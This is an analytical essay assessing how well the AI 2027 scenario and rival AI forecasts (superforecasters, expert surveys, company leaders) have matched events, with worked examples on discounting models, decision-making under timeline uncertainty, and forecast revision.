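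Self-grading matters even more for predictions without numbers, and the authors gave most of theirs good marks. They wrote that their prediction about the danger from AI-assisted biological weapons seemed on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the higher level. The companies were acting as a precaution, based on studies that mainly concerned help for novices. The authors also gave themselves credit for describing how companies train models to follow a written specification, but admitted that this was already true when they published.

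They also acknowledged some misses. The story has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real lead among American companies was between zero and two months. The chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did worse than the ones before it. By August the authors had seen no sign that China had merged its AI projects or prioritized acquiring chips. They also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the security level the story gives OpenBrain. The scenario was more accurate about the gap between the countries. It had Chinese models about six months behind, compared with about four months on an index of capabilities.

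### The lowest grade

Newman, the engineer who had raised Amdahl's law against the take-off forecast, thought the 65% average hid the most important result. The story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the authors graded this "uplift" at only 17%. Newman at first took this to mean that uplift had reached 17% of the predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that it meant 17% of the predicted pace, and that most of the shortfall came from their revised estimate of the starting point.

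Suppose, for example, that forecasters estimate in April that AI makes research 10% faster, and predict that this speedup will reach 30% by December, a gain of 20 points. Later evidence shows that the speedup was actually 0% in April and 15% in December. The gain is then 5 points, or 25% of the predicted pace, if measured from the original estimate of 10%, but 15 points, or 75%, if measured from the corrected figure of 0%.

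Something like this happened in 2025. After the scenario came out, METR published a study in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. The team thinks the 17% is arguably too harsh, but the figure does reflect a real delay. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo later estimated, starting at half the assumed level delays the story by five months. By November 2026, the forecasters had put Anthropic ahead of the scenario on a related measure, AI's contribution to overall progress, because of METR's assessment of the company.

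Revenue was the opposite case. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the story had $18 billion, and within months the leading company's revenue was further ahead of the story. Valuations caught up as well. The authors had graded them at 44% of the predicted pace in February, but a few months later they were close to the $1 trillion that the story gives for April 2026. An official valuation changes only when a company raises money, so a grade based on one can jump in this way without any change in the technology. (A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence made a similar pair of errors for 2025, expecting too much from benchmarks and far too little revenue.)

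Kokotajlo regards revenue as fairly direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, which is hard to fake for long. But millions of people paying for a good assistant can produce the same revenue as a few companies paying for an automated researcher, and only the automated researcher would bring the take-off closer.

### Sixteen-minute tasks

In late 2026, data from inside AI companies let critics check forecasts more directly. Ramez Naam, a novelist and futurist known for predicting the fall in the cost of solar power, used this data in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He argued that influential forecasts, including *AI 2027*, greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research work. Two months earlier, he had made a broader case against rapid AI self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

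OpenAI and Google had published figures on how often their AIs succeed at internal tasks of different lengths. The AIs succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The scenario's chart showed AIs completing tasks that take people months by this time. Naam calculates that the chart overestimated the length of real tasks AIs could complete by a factor of more than 100.

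That factor combines two different errors. Naam also estimated what the time horizon would be on METR's benchmark, and got 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. If the whole gap is a little over 100, the scenario was too high by a factor of only about three on the benchmark scale it used. Another comparison gives a similar result. Lifland and Kokotajlo had said that a scenario-speed run of the April 2025 model reached about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best models, which is a quarter to a third as long.

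The remaining factor of 33 is the gap between the benchmark and the workplace, and the forecasters had expected a gap there. Lifland's requirements for a superhuman coder, a time horizon of ten years on METR's tasks and six months on real work, imply a ratio of 20. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Naam credits the forecasters with recognising the problem, but his finding that the gap kept widening in 2026 is more damaging for them.

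An AI can save a lot of time on longer tasks even if it reaches 80% success only on short ones. Suppose it succeeds at only 40% of tasks that take a researcher eight hours, and checking each attempt takes half an hour. Handing over ten of these tasks saves 32 hours of work and requires five hours of checking. This may be how progress at Anthropic could double while AIs elsewhere were reliable only on short tasks. But the time savings depend on people being able to check the work, and in the second half of *AI 2027* they no longer can, because AIs do a year's research in a week. Naam's figures therefore count against that part of the scenario.

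Naam had little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, so nobody outside the company knows how long a task its AIs can do reliably. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, used Naam's chart to answer a critic who argued that the trends in METR's graph and similar measures suggest very short timelines. The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts rely less on task lengths, so they are less vulnerable to Naam's criticism, but it still applies to the curve in the original forecast.

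### Grading the critics

Critics made predictions too, but these were often less precise and so harder to score. In April 2025, Marcus doubted that there would be useful research agents by the end of that year. By September, customers were paying for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and agents that searched the web for half an hour to answer a question worked much as the scenario had described. Marcus was wrong if those count as research agents, but closer to the truth if a research agent has to choose and run its own experiments, since Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AIs in 2025 helped a lot with coding and much less with other parts of AI research.

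In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus accepted that Claude Code was a real advance. He thought its methods would probably work best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. He also compared people who extend METR's graph indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double in weight in four months and expects the doubling to continue until college. The logic is sound, because few things grow exponentially for long. But the comparison includes no date for when AI's growth should slow, so nobody can grade it.

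A reader's comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) is easier to score. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 80% time horizon at 25 minutes, while the scenario's graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The reader couldn't see how any model would reach four hours by then, and took this as strong evidence against superexponential growth. No model did reach it in 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, a few months after the date on the graph, so the reader's conclusion was too strong.

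In April 2025, Max Harms expected several companies to race closely instead of one leading, and he doubted that China would suddenly see the need to catch up. By August 2026, both predictions had held up better than the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues had replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that even a small lead would matter once AIs were improving very fast. They may still be right, but a lead of a few weeks would give a company much less time to slow down for safety than OpenBrain has in the scenario.

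*My AI Predictions for 2027* is the most direct response to the scenario authors' challenge. It predicts that AI won't outperform most coders or AI researchers and won't substantially speed up software projects. It also rejects the scenario's claim that by July 2027 AI will make a game of 2025 quality in a month. That disagreement will be easy to judge next summer. The prediction about software projects looks poor after METR's findings at Anthropic. The prediction about researchers also looks doubtful, since early tests by P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

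Some critics predicted politics and competition better than *AI 2027* did, but those who expected little from the technology have mostly done worse. Most other forecasters also underestimated AI progress, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### The 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", has the longest record. He published it more than a year before ChatGPT was released. On the *AI 2027* website, his team credits it with foreseeing AIs that reason step by step, using more computation to answer harder questions, American limits on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

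In the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports in late 2022, rather than in mid-2024 as in the scenario. AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in late 2022 instead of 2025. The expected rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

Kokotajlo expected the chip controls and AI's success at Diplomacy later than they came, and he overestimated propaganda's effect on society. In *AI 2027*, the early predictions were too high for benchmark scores and slightly too low for revenue. There is no sign of a consistent bias in these errors, so readers can't improve his forecasts with a simple rule such as adding two years.

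There are good reasons not to read too much into the 2021 record. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his list is informal. One reader wondered whether the few people who followed AI closely in 2021 would have found the scenario fairly standard rather than bold. Kokotajlo's scenario is also famous partly because it did well. If 200 people had written such posts and each had a 1% chance of doing this well by luck, on average two of them would now look like skilled forecasters.

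When a forecaster is picked for past success, the fairest test is their next forecast. Kokotajlo published his next one before anyone knew the results, and progress in 2025 ran at about two-thirds of the speed its numerical predictions implied. That is a good result for such specific claims, but less impressive than the first scenario's reputation would suggest. Neither record covers a take-off, because the 2021 scenario stops in 2026 and these results for the second cover only 2025.

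### Why early hits count for little

*Checking in on AI-2027* had concluded in October 2025 that the scenario's predictions for August were late "by weeks, not months". On OSWorld, the test of basic computer tasks, the authors had expected 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on 29 September, and an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% four days later. (These scores came from a corrected version of the test, on which some models did better than before and others worse.)

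A commenter replied that being a month late on a four-month forecast means events are moving 20–25% slower than predicted. Both descriptions are accurate. At 80% of the predicted speed, the events forecast for January 2027 would happen about five months late, in June.

The commenter also doubted that even a committed sceptic would have made a much larger error over four months. This matters more than the exact speed, because a correct prediction is evidence for a theory only if it was less likely under rival theories. Suppose believers in the scenario give an early prediction an 80% chance, while people who expect progress to level off in 2027 give it 75%. If it comes true, that favours the believers by 80 to 75. Ten independent correct predictions would favour them by less than 2 to 1, and these predictions aren't independent, since most of them follow from the same few trends.

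Another commenter agreed with most of the technical story through 2026 but began to disagree at Agent-2, which makes human researchers helpful but no longer necessary. None of the predictions graded so far tests that disagreement. Newman wrote that the explosive and gradual views of AI don't diverge until AI is very strong. Lifland objected that there would be evidence before then, and Newman changed the sentence to say that they don't diverge "much". Lifland worries that people will overlook this evidence because it won't be obvious. AI's measured effect on the pace of research is probably the best such evidence, but it received the lowest grade in February and had the poorest data.

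The pace multiplier has a similar limit. It measures only how fast events are moving and assumes they will follow the story's path. If AI automated most coding on schedule and research then stalled for lack of chips, every multiplier could be close to 1 until the stall. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the claims about alignment are even harder to score. Anyone can look up a benchmark result, but a company's statement that its model has the right goals stays unresolved until something goes badly wrong.

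Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect the grading to settle quickly whether the take-off would begin in 2027. In February 2026, they guessed that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident either way.

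## Weighing a scenario against other forecasts and acting on it

A reader can also compare *AI 2027* with the other main forecasts, which come from superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting politics and world events), AI researchers, the leaders of AI companies, and websites that combine many people's predictions. Their forecasts differ by decades, and superforecasters have recently done worse on AI than the other specialists.

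### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in a tournament about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, then revised them in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes for accuracy, so on those questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer.

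The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. When superforecasters were asked to assume that human-level AI arrives by 2070, their figure rose only to about 1%, so their low estimate wasn't just due to expecting AI to arrive late.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly changed participants' minds. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because a wrong answer about the distant future would never embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried the others were.

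The choice of participants and the wording of the questions also affect such numbers. Of the experts, 42% had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Among members of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of them were about AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

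| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI by between two and four to one. If they were independent, together they would favour it by about 65 to 1. But all four happened because language models improved faster than most people expected, so the combined evidence is much weaker.

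Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which is a modest point in favour of the *AI 2027* team's habit of starting from one. (The rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.)

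People's accuracy on these questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risks. The superforecasters' misses are therefore good reason to distrust their dates for AI, but little reason to replace their 0.38% risk estimate with the experts' 3%.

### Later panels and surveys

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

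*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

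These dates sound earlier than they are because they are conditional. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), and would not reach 50% until between 2050 and 2065.

The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened, which implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, as it had since 2019. But the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, which means the horizon would then take at least three years to double a little more than once. The two medians may come from different people, but nothing in the trend suggested such a sudden slowdown. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

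Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. In 2022, they were much more sceptical of AI progress than the experts, but on both questions they now expect faster progress.

Questions about what a panel will later agree on are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after titotal helped explain an error in how it had presented one such question, according to a reader's comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

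Surveys of AI researchers give earlier dates and higher risks. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In December 2024, the typical researcher gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Earlier rounds gave 2061 in 2016 and 2047 in 2023. But when asked when every *occupation* could be automated, the researchers answered 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on either date.

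Half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In 2023, the median had been 5%, and Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. These figures aren't comparable with the tournament's 3%, because a future in which people survive without power counts in the survey but not in the tournament.

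Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. But the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. Those researchers know the most about the newest models.

### Who has been closest

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

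Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. He says his mistake was assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade.

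Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic together would be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

When events move faster than most people expected, whoever predicted the fastest progress looks best, even without skill. Company leaders also have a reason to sound optimistic, because they use their predictions to raise money. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now, which matters at least as much as a benchmark for predicting a robot economy in 2029.

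Other reviews found smaller errors. In Epoch AI's survey *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters predicted 62% and AI scored 82%. An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as growth in computing power.

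Prediction markets, where people bet money, are less useful here than they sound. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that they cover few questions and that people exploit the exact wording of the rules. AI systems may soon be a better source. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 and others came second and fifth. But those questions had answers within months. About a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse when researchers tested them on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Most of what people want to know about a take-off is conditional.

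Recent results suggest that AI experts and people who extend trends predict the speed of AI progress better than superforecasters do. No group has a record of predicting takeover or extinction that would justify preferring its forecasts.

### Discounting a model for being wrong

Lifland's two models in April 2025 gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, but his all-things-considered median was 2030. Anyone who uses a model has to make some adjustment like this to allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

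A simple way to do it is to mix the model with an outside view, meaning an estimate that doesn't rely on it. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by some date, and someone who ignored the model would say 5%. If they trust the model 70%, their answer is:

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% = 36.5%

The next table shows how the answer changes with the amount of trust and with a less sceptical outside view.

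| Trust in the model | Outside view of 5% | Outside view of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.5% | 47% |
| 70% | 36.5% | 41% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 35% |
| 30% | 18.5% | 29% |

Discounting also makes the median later. If the outside view gives 10% by the date the mixture reaches 50%, the model must give about 67% by then (0.7 × 67% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 50%). If the model's forecast has a long tail of late dates, that can be years after its own median.

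Running the same sum backwards shows how much trust in a method a forecaster's published figures imply. Before the corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted, Lifland's time-horizon method gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, while his own estimate was about 20%. If the outside view is 5%, those figures imply only 30% trust in the method. Lifland had a second model and didn't derive his estimate this way, but the result shows how heavily he discounted a calculation that many readers took at face value.

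Readers can easily count the same evidence twice, for example by treating a colleague's opinion as an outside view when the colleague got it from the model. They can also wrongly assume that if a model is wrong, the true dates must be later. Since 2025, many outside views of AI have predicted slower progress than occurred, so mixing a fast model's forecast with the superforecasters' opinions would often have made the forecast worse.

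### Very broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the argument over short and long AI timelines is mostly a mistake. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, he argues that people should spread their probability over a very wide range of dates, because well-informed people still disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range is assuming that the others have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly. Many people known for short or long timelines have wide distributions themselves.

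Kokotajlo is one of them. In the forecast Ord cites, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord converts this into a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% during all later terms. He thinks a policymaker who heard only "four years" would imagine something like three to five.

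| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | By March 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI could take over if misaligned, and doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
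| Panel's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain only some of the spread. The researchers' milestone includes physical work and is harder to reach than the panel's, yet the researchers expected it sooner. Ord's own 80% interval runs from three to 100 years.

Ord's argument from disagreement is strongest when there is no way to tell which experts are more reliable. By late 2026 there was some evidence about this, since the people who expected slow progress had mostly made less accurate forecasts. That justifies moving probability towards earlier dates, but not ruling out late ones, because forecasting benchmarks well doesn't show who is right about the remaining obstacles. A forecast can also cover a wide range of dates and still have an early median, as Kokotajlo's does.

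Ord wants governments to hedge by preparing more for early dates than their probability alone would justify, since that is when people will be least prepared. He argues that a minister can't use uncertainty about timing as an excuse to pick whichever date is convenient, just as a mayor can't ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to disappear, because it probably won't until AI is already changing the world.

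Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving before then. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, and is still the better choice if, arriving in time, it would do more than 1.25 times (1 / 0.8) as much good as the best quick project. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the book would more likely than not be too late, so it would have to do more than twice as much good. People who agree that timelines are broad can therefore reasonably choose different work.

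A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* accepted most of Ord's points but thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines, partly because such work does little harm if AI comes later. Another reader disputed the claim of little harm, because companies such as Anthropic have justified building powerful AI on the grounds that it is coming soon anyway. Acting on an early date can harm everyone if the date is wrong, but this concern applies much more to speeding up AI development than to writing an emergency plan.

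### Whether to act on a weak model

After auditing the timelines model, titotal advised people not to base life decisions on models without strong theoretical or empirical support, and to choose plans that hold up under great uncertainty. Dropping out of university or spending one's savings because of a faulty model is hard to undo.

Lifland replied that nobody can avoid assuming something about timelines. Law school, for example, has a high upfront cost and pays off over a career. Someone who enrolls without considering AI is acting as if AGI were far away, while avoiding every long commitment assumes it might be close. He prefers to combine a model with intuition, because the alternative is intuition alone. He imagines an applicant who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving during the degree and decides that this is low enough to enroll.

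Some invented payoffs can show when the forecast would change that decision. Suppose that going to law school instead of taking a job now leaves someone $250,000 worse off if AGI arrives during the degree, $100,000 worse off if it arrives in the ten years afterwards, and $500,000 better off if it arrives later or never.

| Forecast | During the degree | In the next ten years | Later or never | Average result of going |
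|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2% | 8% | 90% | +$437,000 |
| Broad | 10% | 30% | 60% | +$245,000 |
| Fast | 50% | 30% | 20% | −$55,000 |

The applicant should take the place under either the slow or the broad forecast. Someone torn between the slow and fast forecasts should take it unless they give the fast one a probability above about 89%. In this case titotal's warning and Lifland's method lead to the same advice, that a shaky model predicting AGI very soon is not a good enough reason to give up the place. But if a legal career were worth only $200,000 more than the alternative, the threshold would fall to 59%, and the quality of the model would matter much more.

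An applicant could also wait. If they gave the slow and fast forecasts equal weight, and a year's delay would reveal which was right, the information would be worth up to $27,500, because it would avoid a $55,000 loss half the time. If Ord is right that the uncertainty won't clear up in time, the delay is worth less.

Lifland generally agrees with choosing plans that cope with extreme uncertainty, but says the advice is hard to interpret without numbers. If extreme uncertainty means that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance that it arrives during a three-year degree is 0.3%. If it means giving 20% weight to executives who put that chance at 60%, their opinion alone contributes 12 percentage points. Both interpretations could pass for humility, but the second gives a chance at least 40 times as high.

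His argument is stronger on this point, because a decision depends on some probability even if nobody writes it down. But not every model improves on intuition. A hidden error can make someone more confident than they would have been without the model, which is why the discount matters.

### Plans for more than one future

Governments face the same problem with more at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and in *AI as Normal Technology* they warn against compromising between rival forecasts. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help if superintelligence is near, but if AI develops slowly, doing so would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to find flaws and build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make society more resilient in either case, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies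 to report accidents, hiring technical experts into government and strengthening defences against cyberattacks.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND give similar advice without rejecting the forecasts. They want governments to prepare responses and decide now which events would make them reconsider. Their examples include an AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI carrying out more than half of AI research. Governments can also wait for different evidence depending on the policy. They can base retraining programmes on actual job losses, but they have to base security measures on what AI can do, before anyone uses it to cause harm.

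Such triggers work only if people agree on how to measure them. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code but people still choose the research directions, so people could disagree about whether AI was doing "half the research".

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter, thezvi, that a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. A ten-year programme to train safety researchers makes the first mistake unless something else covers the next year. A campaign that uses up all its money and credibility on warnings about 2027 makes the second.

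Mowshowitz sees a somewhat less than 50% chance that an AI in 2027 will be able to fully automate AI research. He has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if it arrives that soon. Nothing yet passes his own test for that goal, which is part of why he wants more time. Smaller plans can pass the test, such as a company improving its security now, because the company benefits whether the take-off comes in one year or in ten.

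All of these writers reject planning around a single date and favour preparations that would be useful over a wide range of dates. People who disagree about probabilities can still agree on priorities. In the 2022 tournament, experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, but both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 to spend on reducing the risks to humanity.

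They disagree about expensive measures that help in only one kind of future, and appealing to resilience doesn't settle the disagreement. Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. Strict limits on AI development would be worth 200 points if a fast take-off is coming and do 50 points of harm if it isn't, while better defences would be worth 30 points either way. If *p* is the chance of a fast take-off, the limits are the better choice when 200*p* − 50(1 − *p*) > 30, which means when *p* is above 32%. Choosing the defences therefore still depends on a forecast that *p* is below 32%, even though they help equally in both cases.

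## Revising a forecast and reporting its uncertainty

A government that relied on the AI Futures Project for that probability might have changed its policy twice between April 2025 and November 2026, because Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later for most of a year and then earlier again.

### How the dates moved

The table shows their medians, but not every row is for the same milestone. From easiest to hardest, the three milestones are the Automated Coder, the superhuman AI researcher and AGI.

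| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (was late 2029) | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
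| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (was end of 2028) | 2027 (was about 2030) |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, who had set out his reasons in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought 2025 might well bring unusually fast progress, but it hadn't. He doubted that AIs would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a month by the start of 2028. He also saw a reasonable case that the year's evidence made full automation of AI research by 2033 more likely, because METR's trend had held up. But he thought the reasons for later dates were stronger. A steady year can make both very early and very late dates less likely, which a median alone doesn't show.

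Lifland said he moved his forecast to 2033 because of the corrections that titotal and Johnson had prompted and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. He then moved it to 2035 because of early results from the AI Futures Model. Much of the delay in his forecast therefore came from changes to models. Kokotajlo's stated reason in November was that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

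In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction and moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier, three months after the new model came out. In July he told an interviewer, in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that he expected full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. He cited growth in task lengths and revenue, though he didn't expect revenue to keep growing at its recent rate, which would take Anthropic's revenue to $10 trillion a year within two years.

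In August, Lifland was still adding time to his forecast for possible unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He was glad he had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, and wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that his 2030 forecast for the superhuman coder now looked "more right" than the model's. Three months later, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027.

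The main reason for that last change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used it and other data to estimate in several ways when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AIs' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
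| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, so they may be too slow. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the second too fast.

The last method is the least convincing. Very few of the model's simulated futures contained a speed-up this large, so the method discards nearly all of them and relies on the rest, which may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong in the model but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. When they also required a slower speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later. The evidence for moving the forecast earlier is good, but the particular month in 2027 depends on a model that had just failed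 badly.

### Did they change their minds too much?

Forecasters who never change their dates are ignoring the news, but large changes every time may mean they had no good reason for any of the dates. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November change, but complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have made a large part of it months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster internal progress. He asked whether people had really needed three people from METR to convince them.

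If he is right, the jump was partly a late correction. Rational forecasters can't predict the direction of their own next revision, because expecting to raise a probability next month is already a reason to raise it today. Lifland's AGI median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. He recalls that in 2021 he distrusted early dates because he thought belief in them drew people to AI safety. That was a reasonable worry, but the run of changes suggests that he gave it too much weight for too long.

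Medians aren't ideal for this check, however, because they can move without surprising news. Suppose an event has a 13% chance of happening in each year until it happens. The median is then always about five years away, so each year without the event moves the median a year later. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years in the nine months to January 2026, which is more than the passage of time would explain.

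A better test uses the probability that one fixed event will happen by a fixed deadline. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published such a test in 2021. It compares a forecast's movement with the fall in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability *p*. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when the forecaster is sure either way. For a rational forecaster, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average.

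The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let *p* be today's probability and *q* tomorrow's. Rational forecasters don't expect to move in either direction, so the average of *q* over everything they might learn is *p*. It follows that:

average of (*q* − *p*)² = average of *q*² − *p*²

The average fall in uncertainty is (*p* − *p*²) minus the average of (*q* − *q*²). The *p* and the average *q* cancel, which again leaves the average of *q*² minus *p*².

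Suppose someone gives an event a 40% chance and is about to learn whether it happened. Their forecast has a 40% chance of rising 60 points and a 60% chance of falling 40 points. The average squared change is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, which equals the drop in uncertainty from 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to zero.

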